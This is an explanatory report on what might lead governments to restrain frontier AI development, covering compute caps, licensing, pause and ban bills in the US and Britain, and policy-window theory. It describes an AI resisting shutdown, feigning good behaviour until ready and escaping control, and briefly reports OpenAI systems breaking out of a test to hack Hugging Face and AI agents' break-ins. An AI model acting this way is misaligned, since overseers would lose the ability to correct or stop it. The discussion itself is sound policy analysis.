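# What would move governments from regulating the AI industry to restraining advanced AI development

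## How restraining AI development differs from regulating AI companies

Governments can regulate the AI industry by setting rules on how companies make and sell their products while development continues, or they can restrain development itself by limiting how capable AI systems may become, how fast companies develop them, or whether anyone builds them at all. Nearly all AI law so far is regulation. The case for restraint comes mainly from people who worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and about the superintelligence that may follow, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all tasks.

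### The argument that AI could threaten human survival

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the field therefore has no robust way to steer what it builds. If a company built a system that outperformed people at science, hacking, persuasion and strategy, its goals might differ from the ones its makers intended. The system would then have reason to resist correction, because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, and it would be better at resisting than people would be at correcting it. Humanity could permanently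 lose control of its future. Barnett and Scher think extinction is the likely result, and they treat loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon.

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Whether AI is one remains in dispute, and no measurement settles the question. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts his own odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side". The argument that AI is an existential threat concerns systems that do not yet exist, and its most questionable step is the one from imperfect training to goals that conflict badly with human ones.

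### Exhaust limits and the end of petrol cars

Laws on cars include both regulation and restraint. Exhaust limits are regulation because they set how clean engines must be. A carmaker that meets them may sell as many petrol cars as it likes, and next year's engine may be more powerful than this year's. A ban on selling new petrol cars from a given date is restraint, because a carmaker cannot keep selling them by meeting a standard.

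Proposals to restrain AI tend to target training, whereas a law on petrol cars can wait until the point of sale because an unsold car doesn't pollute. Once an AI system has been trained, it can be copied at almost no cost. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay by Anthony Aguirre on preventing artificial general intelligence, warns that once a company has built a system at great expense, the pressure to use it will be enormous and someone may leak or steal it. Training is also easier to monitor. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power on specialised chips that are scarce and hard to make, and officials can count chips far more easily than they can track copies of a program.

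The European Union and California use compute to decide which AI developers take on extra duties, but they allow developers to exceed their thresholds. Lawmakers most often define a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, according to Third Way, an American think tank. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models above 10²⁵ operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and applies in full only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. About eighteen models had passed the European threshold by May 2026, according to estimates in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American, European and voluntary rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap on compute instead, with no more than 10²⁷ operations in total behind any AI output and no more than 10²⁰ per second while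 a system runs.

A company's decision to stop is not restraint in this sense either, because the company can also decide to restart. In September 2026, Parekh noted in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

### The scale of measures

Between a duty to publish and an outright ban lie several intermediate measures. They run roughly in order of severity.

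| Measure | What it involves | If officials take no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Development goes on |
| Outside testing | Independent experts examine a model | Development goes on |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release a model | The developer may not proceed |
| Power to stop a particular model | Officials may order a halt to one system | Development goes on |
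| Timed pause | All work of some kind stops until a date or a condition | Work stays stopped until then |
| Ban | Nobody may build systems of some kind, with no planned end | Work stays stopped |

Legislators have largely agreed on disclosure. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills and the European code of practice, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Legislators have agreed less on requiring outside testing. New York's put it in their bill but took it out before the governor signed, and California's added it in July 2025 and later removed it, while Illinois kept it.

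Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under a disclosure law, development can continue unless the government finds grounds to stop it, whereas a licensing law requires the developer to show that the work is safe enough before it begins. Keep the Future Human proposes a tiered system in which developers of weaker systems would only notify the authorities, while those in the top tier would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development. How much licensing restrains development depends on what the licence covers and how freely officials grant it. A licence required only to sell finished models would not limit training, and licensing would not restrain any developer if the agency approved every application. OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023.

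A power to stop one model goes further than licensing because it can block a system that a company has already paid to develop, though all other models remain allowed by default. The US government came close to using such a power in June 2026. On 12 June it issued an export directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. It had lifted the limits by 30 June, after a Commerce Department review of national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected the company to reactivate both models for their users. The directive limited who could use the models but did not restrict training.

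Proposed pauses vary widely in length. Barnett and Scher want a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until the field had justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophe, which they accept might take decades. They propose first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to stop on demand. Pacing is a milder measure, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AIs above a set level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* already lists licensing regimes and both temporary and permanent pauses among the field's proposals.

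### What was in force by December 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier AI law in force in the United States or the European Union capped or halted training. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal for federal oversight, was still a bill in July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

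Stronger measures had been proposed, including bills to ban superintelligence in both the US and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) and require federal permission for other advanced work. It was still a draft in mid-November, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

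The evidence is weaker for the rest of the world. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world struggling to agree in September 2026, even as leading developers endorsed a slower pace. Parekh, drawing on the *New York Times* later that month, described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", with China staying "pragmatic". These accounts make a binding cap elsewhere unlikely but don't rule one out.

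### Five steps, each of which can fail

To restrain advanced AI development, a government must come to believe the threat is real, give it priority over its other aims, settle on a remedy, obtain the authority to impose that remedy, and keep it in force.

A statute can mention AI risk even if the legislators who voted for it don't believe AI could endanger humanity. CSIS found that current American state bills define a catastrophe by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, and that most list loss of control over AI among the risks. A legislator can vote for such a bill while thinking of an AI company as something like a chemical plant, which is dangerous if badly run but is no threat to the species.

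A leader may also accept that the danger is real but put other goals first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would bar the release of models with major security implications until a process had proven them safe. The order issued in June made participation voluntary. CSIS discusses this alongside the administration's consistent aim of winning the AI race with China and removing rules that might slow it. Officials were worried enough to consider a mandatory process, but their other aims seem to have outweighed that worry.

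Even a government convinced that it should restrain AI has to say exactly what it forbids. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica asks whether that covers a programmer who uses an AI coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly objects that the Sanders bill would ban AI with traits that its own sponsors attribute to systems already in use. A cap on compute avoids much of this problem because officials can count operations without defining intelligence. But Keep the Future Human concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, and that better algorithms could force the cap lower and lower until it hardly mattered.

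The question of authority came up in Bloomington, Indiana, in November 2026. On 4 November the city council voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits, after amending the ordinance to narrow it. Its sponsor, Dave Rollo, called the technology "a deadly risk for everyone". The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. She questioned whether the city had the legal authority and how it could enforce a prohibition without monitoring people's private digital activity, Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. She also feared for local investment, so the disagreement was partly about priorities. The evening before the veto, Rollo had told a council meeting that the ordinance did not cover the AI that local firms and Indiana University were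 using. Six of the nine council members can override the veto, but the ordinance would still not restrict training.

The measure also has to last. The June export directive lasted eighteen days, and the European Union has postponed some duties under its AI Act, a far milder law than any cap. A Halt on Barnett and Scher's terms would have to last perhaps decades, despite elections, lobbying and impatience for AI's benefits.

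### Why willingness to regulate is not enough

A politician who favours regulating AI companies may not favour restraining AI development. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and included provisions for fully shutting down models above certain risk thresholds. A year later he signed S.B. 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which mainly requires developers to disclose their precautions. One of Newsom's objections to the earlier bill was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. CSIS found no such shutdown provision in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Across the states, modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became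 law, while the most demanding ones failed.

This kind of regulation spares leaders the hardest choices. They don't have to believe that humanity could die out, because fear of a cyberattack is reason enough to ask for a safety plan. They also don't have to choose between safety and growth, because the companies keep building AI. A law that lets officials read a safety plan doesn't give them the power to forbid a training run.

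Regulation can still help with some of the later steps. The plan in Keep the Future Human begins with mandatory reporting of compute, and a cap on compute would be very hard to enforce without it. A government that has spent years testing models and tracking compute will find it easier to draft and carry out restraints, but it may be no more willing to impose them.

### Four views of what happens next

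Researchers and campaigners disagree about what would lead a government to take all five steps, and about whether it should take them at all. Some think belief is the step that matters, and that leaders who become convinced human survival is at stake will find ways to complete the others. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but small enough to survive.

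Others expect argument to fail and think a disaster could move governments instead, because sudden, visible harm can push a problem to the top of their agenda. Keep the Future Human says the change could come from intense advocacy or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster", and expresses hope that it will come from advocacy.

Others look to voters to push for restraint, since a politician who doubts the danger may still fear losing a seat over it. Wilkins reports that after the November 2026 midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

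The view opposed to all of these is that governments should regulate AI without restraining its development. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, while Lorica would by default apply existing laws sector by sector.

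## The view that leaders will act once they believe survival is at stake

Governments usually restrain an industry after it has hurt people. Some people expect leaders to restrain AI before it causes such harm, once they believe survival is at stake, because the leaders themselves would be among the casualties if AI went badly wrong.

### The office-holder's own stake

A minister who ignores warnings about a chemical plant takes little personal risk. If it explodes, the minister is somewhere else, and can visit the site, order an inquiry and pass the law that campaigners had wanted for years. Waiting may even help the minister, since the disaster brings support the law lacked. Leaders who ignore climate change also take little personal risk, because most of the damage will come after they have left office.

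An AI system that had slipped out of human control would endanger the leaders themselves. To keep running and hold on to its resources, it would have to stop ministers, generals and police chiefs from shutting it down. They would lose their power and might die along with everyone else. They also couldn't count on a smaller accident to warn them, since a system able to defeat a government might also be able to behave well until it was ready. Even a leader who cared nothing for the public would then have a reason to act early. People who argue this way conclude that the obstacle is mostly inattention. Few politicians have followed the reasoning, and explaining it to them is much easier than overcoming a real conflict of interest.

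Two bills from 2026 come close to writing this argument into their definitions of superintelligence. The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines a superintelligent system by its capacity to neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes in its definition any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

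How strongly self-interest pushes a leader to act depends on the odds of catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade comes to about 1% a year, or 4% over an American president's four-year term. No regulator would accept that risk in an aircraft, but a leader weighs it against political damage that is close to certain. And if the danger comes late in the decade, a successor will face most of it.

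A self-interested leader also has to consider how much of the risk their own decision would remove. A prime minister who halts work in one country while it continues in another takes on the full burden of stopping but removes only part of the risk. A leader who fears for their own life can therefore want the danger gone without having a reason to act alone.

### What governments did about the atomic bomb

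People who hold this view often point out, correctly, that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had set one off. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt had a committee on the subject by October. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb might need only a small quantity of one form of uranium, and by 1942 the United States had begun the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. The whole effort rested on a forecast until the first test in July 1945.

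However, the forecast led Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to race to build the bomb, because they believed the physicists and feared that Germany would build it first. When Niels Bohr urged both men in 1944 to plan for international control before the weapon was ready, they turned him down.

Serious proposals for restraint came after Hiroshima. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, for the United States, and Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, each offered the United Nations a plan to rid the world of atomic weapons. Baruch wanted inspection and control in place before America gave up its bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs outlawed and destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. The comparison therefore supports the claim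 that leaders will act on a scientific warning much more than the claim that they will respond with restraint.

The usual reply is that superintelligent AI differs from a bomb, which does what its owner wants and is therefore useful to a frightened leader. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield, and as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. If he is right, no country would gain anything by winning the race.

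I think that is where the comparison turns, and it asks for a very particular belief.

A leader can take superintelligence very seriously and still want to race for it. Donald Trump told his audience in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and promised to keep America's lead over China. His position resembles Roosevelt's. A leader will prefer restraint only if they believe that nobody, including their own side, could control such a system.

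The nuclear case does offer one encouraging domestic precedent. Within a year of the first bombs, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal agency ownership of nearly all fissile material in the United States and shut private firms out. But the government had paid for the work, and no shareholders stood to lose large sums.

### What brings a politician to the belief

Politicians used to policing companies already believe that firms will risk other people's safety for profit, which is part of believing that AI threatens human survival. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the senator attacks "Big Tech oligarchs" and Greg Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Someone with this view can easily accept that an AI company could lose control of its product, but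 it is much harder to accept that the product could cause human extinction. Distrust of companies doesn't lead to that conclusion, because the danger would remain even if the developer were honest and careful.

People's comfort with state power seems to affect which remedy they choose more than whether they believe survival is at stake. Sanders and Casar, both on the American left, want a new cabinet-level department. Yet Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, also backs a British ban, and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders. People on the right can come to the belief through concern for national security, even if they generally dislike regulators.

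Testimony from scientists and company insiders has reached the top of the British government at least twice. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he announced what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models and has become the government's main source of advice on them, but he did not restrict AI development. Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer of 2026, gave a similar account of what had changed his mind.

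Some insiders go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, also endorsed it and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sobel cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

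### What keeps others from it

Many people read such warnings as advertising. A chief executive who says a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which helps when raising money. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, notes the argument that doom-saying is another form of hype and that society should attend to AI's effects on people now. This suspicion is reasonable towards executives, but it applies poorly to Scholz and Cerón Uribe, who endorsed a bill that could send people in their own line of work to prison.

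Present harms can distract politicians from the risk of extinction, but can also draw their attention to it. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs in November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had brought AI to his attention. But the natural response to a cyberattack is better cyber defence, and a government can spend a great deal on that without restraining AI development.

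Trust in ordinary rules is easier to document because ministers state it as policy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), Goldsmith asked the government what it was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September that Britain relies on existing regulators to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That works for a medical tool or a lending program, but it does little about a system that misbehaves in its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's systems did that July when they broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

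Fear of ridicule is harder to document, because politicians who keep quiet for that reason rarely admit it. The way believers talk hints at it. Sobel opened his July article by conceding that uncontrollable AI had long been a subject for screenwriters, and Burnham assured MPs that he did not mean "to alarm anybody". Many of the most outspoken also have little career left to lose. Sanders is 85, peers never face the voters, and 15 former ministers signed the British letter for a ban. This pattern is weak evidence, because Casar and Sobel don't fit it.

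It is hard to establish how many legislators hold this belief. Sobel wrote that by July 2026 more than 125 parliamentarians had joined a coalition that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and supports ControlAI's demand for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That would be roughly a tenth of the members of the two houses at Westminster. But these are supporters who chose to join, not a sample of legislators, and the total omits those who heard ControlAI's case and declined. The coalition also asked for regulation, a milder demand than a ban. The September letter asking for a ban carried a little over 70 names, although its organisers may have had less time to collect them.

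### Sanders moves from data centres to a ban

Sanders came to support a ban on superintelligence through older concerns about economic power. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to block the construction of new data centres until Congress had regulated AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes under way, Noor writes in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. To end the moratorium, a safety law would have to protect working families, privacy and civil rights, as well as the future of humanity.

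That bill was already a form of restraint, because a shortage of data centres would slow AI development. Sanders proposed it when survival was only one of several concerns on his list, which counts somewhat against the idea that leaders must first believe AI could cause extinction. But his next bill, proposed in June, would create a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would share out the gains from AI without restraining its development.

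Sanders had changed his emphasis by September. On the 3rd, he and Casar announced a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. Walker calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The announcement relied heavily on the companies' own words and conduct, listing the summer's break-ins by AI agents and quoting promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders argued that company leaders who admit they are losing control should not be free to make their products more advanced.

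The two men unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, though it did not yet have a number. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the pause would last until that department had set safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before they began work and get approval before releasing systems to the public. Casar pointed out that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. He also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and praised medical breakthroughs.

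Sanders and Casar's plan had poor prospects from the start. Republicans controlled Congress, and its members had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. On the day the plan was announced, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Sympathisers also disagreed about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their plan and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people objected to any mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

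Trump expects superintelligence but does not appear to believe that it threatens survival. He wants to own it, and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Congress is harder to read, since a legislator who thinks the danger is real may still put competition with China first. Sanders and Casar believed the danger was real, treated it as a priority and proposed a remedy, but lacked the votes to make it law.

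### ControlAI and the Sobel bill

In Britain the campaign for a ban began well before the summer's incidents. ControlAI briefs MPs and peers on what its *Superintelligent AI* calls an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", then asks them to support its demands in public. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax urged the government to recognise that threat openly, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international prohibition. He credited ControlAI with help on the speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that reprints parliamentary debates. He also told the House that he had been interested in the subject since reading a book about it as a young man, which suggests that briefings may work partly by finding people who were ready to believe in the risk.

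By December 2025, Sobel had argued in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025) that superintelligence should be regulated. After the Hugging Face break-in, he called for a "kill switch", a government power to shut down dangerous AI, and promised a bill to prohibit superintelligence. The incident evidently added urgency to a concern he already had.

He introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to propose legislation. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) confirms that ControlAI drafted the text. The table compares ControlAI's draft with the American bill. The version Sobel introduced may differ in wording from that draft.

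| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Those that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Those that could seriously damage national security by defeating the state's own forces and institutions |
| Work short of superintelligence | Advanced development pauses until safety rules exist | A ban on automating AI research, and compulsory precautions against gains in four dangerous skills |
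| Enforcement | A new federal department | The Home Secretary, with powers to inspect and suspend |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | The "corporate death penalty" | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Action abroad | Seek international agreements and use export controls | Seek a treaty and hold ministerial meetings at least twice a year |

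The draft would cover much more than hypothetical machines. Developers would have to filter training data to avoid improving AI systems' skills in hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The clause on automated research would make it a crime to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI development without human approval at each main stage. Leading companies are already moving towards automated AI development. The Home Secretary could use an emergency power to halt an activity for six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. But the offences would cover only work done in Britain or directed into Britain from abroad.

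Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to support it. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, as well as Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

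The bill had little hope without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. The second reading, at which MPs would first debate the bill's principle, was due on 13 November, but it seems that no debate took place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate that the Plaid Cymru MP was to lead on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that description is right, MPs cannot have debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. The bill may have run out of time or fallen to a single objection, as most bills of this kind do.

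Sobel believed the threat was serious and had a remedy, but as a backbencher he had no authority to impose it. He acknowledged this in July, when he wrote that the bill might not deliver an international agreement but would "compel the government to reckon with the threats". His attempt is therefore better judged by what the government came to think about those threats.

### Burnham's change of mind

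Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models. In office Labour hesitated, and in February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham when he was about to become prime minister. When asked about AI legislation in mid-July, the government pointed to a bill to make regulation serve growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

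The summer's incidents moved ministers part of the way toward restraint. On 7 September the minister for AI told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, but he also wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI and not watch the next technological revolution "happen elsewhere" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 23 September he wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

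On 29 November the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. This warning from the government's own experts is close to the argument against waiting for a disaster.

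Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and called for "a line in the sand". He said he was intervening because of the institute, conversations with other leaders, and talks with AI companies, where some people had told him it was necessary. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said AI would top the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four proposed guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good and out of the wrong hands.

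Openness and independent checks are familiar forms of regulation, but requiring human control could be far more demanding. A government that applied that requirement literally would have to stop any system whose developer couldn't demonstrate control, and the institute had just told Burnham how weak the evidence for future control was. He didn't propose a power to stop such systems, or a pause or ban.

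Britain thus got further than the United States. Within about five months, and without a mass-casualty disaster, a prime minister with little interest in AI came to treat loss of control as a real prospect and a high priority. As of early December, a few days after he spoke, his government had stalled on the choice of remedy.

Supporters of the view can reply that Burnham doesn't yet believe survival is at stake, which fits his words, since he spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" and never of extinction. But if they treat every leader who fails to act as an unbeliever, no evidence could ever count against the view. A better test would look at how leaders who have said publicly that AI might permanently escape human control used their power. Sobel and Fairfax asked for a ban, but neither runs a government. Sunak was running one in October 2023, when he warned that humanity could, in the most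 extreme cases, lose control of AI completely. In the same speech he declined to rush into regulation, but he also called such a loss of control unlikely, so even he is a doubtful case.

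## The view that only a disaster will bring restraint

Many people who work on AI policy expect leaders to stay about where Burnham stood in late November 2026, worried but without a remedy, until AI has killed people or done damage that nobody can ignore. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments find it hard to justify acting against an abstract technical risk, even when the expected benefit is large. They may therefore be willing to discuss pauses and limits on deployment only after an incident, when they would be responding to an actual failure instead of a forecast.

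Some campaigners go further and hope for such an incident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls that hope awful and says it is a fantasy to think small disasters will win the argument without any effort by campaigners. There is good historical evidence that disasters help restrictive laws pass, but much weaker evidence that nothing else will.

### How an event opens a policy window

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, legislative staff and lobbyists in Washington to find out why government takes up some subjects while others wait for decades. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes three mostly separate streams. The first is the problems competing for officials' attention. The second is the remedies that specialists develop and debate for years, whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The third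 is politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians think the public mood is. A law becomes possible when all three meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to connect them, usually an advocate who already has a remedy and has been looking for a problem to attach it to.

Statistics can show that a problem exists, but Kingdon thought problems often needed a push, such as a crisis, to get officials' attention. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, later described the kind of crisis that provides this push. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He called such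 events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is one of the clearest examples of a disaster leading to legislation. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and few people outside the industry and the relevant committees cared. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The public saw the oiled birds at the same time as legislators, so the industry couldn't quietly agree on an explanation with its regulators first. Legislators who had been free to ignore the subject now had to explain why no law existed. Committees held hearings, and members revived bills they had drafted during the deadlock. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised the amount shipowners had to pay for spills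 and phased in double hulls for tankers. The act made shipping oil safer and more expensive, but didn't limit how much oil anyone could ship.

Most disasters lead to less change. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the cause. DeLeo and colleagues add that windows for policy change rarely open because of a single event, and tend to open as experience of similar events builds up. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland's own model of how governments learn from disasters, in his 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, also relies on accumulated experience.

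A crisis can also produce many laws that do nothing to prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 drew far more attention than SARS, Ebola or bird flu had. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. They funded relief, testing and treatment or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was designed to stop another pandemic from starting. The pandemic also fit Birkland's definition poorly, because it spread over weeks, struck everywhere, and was known to officials before the public. Harm from AI could arrive in the same way, with frauds and break-ins increasing but no single day on which everyone notices.

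### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in public concern. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve it. Interest declines once they learn what a solution would require, and after that the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. According to Simonpoli (2023), interest declines because some people become discouraged, others realise that change would threaten their own position, and others get bored, often just as a newer issue arrives.

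Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, mainly of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, as Downs would predict. But across defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. These counts are weak evidence of whether the agencies did any good, but they suggest that a burst of concern can have effects that outlast it.

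Public alarm usually leaves behind an agency with a budget, staff who want to keep their jobs, and groups that depend on its work. Peters and Hogwood point out that these people have the means to resist later changes. A pause on AI development would have far fewer natural defenders, since the people it protected could never know that it had saved them. The companies under it would lobby constantly to end it. A government that wanted a pause to outlast public alarm would probably have to create an agency with a stake in enforcing it.

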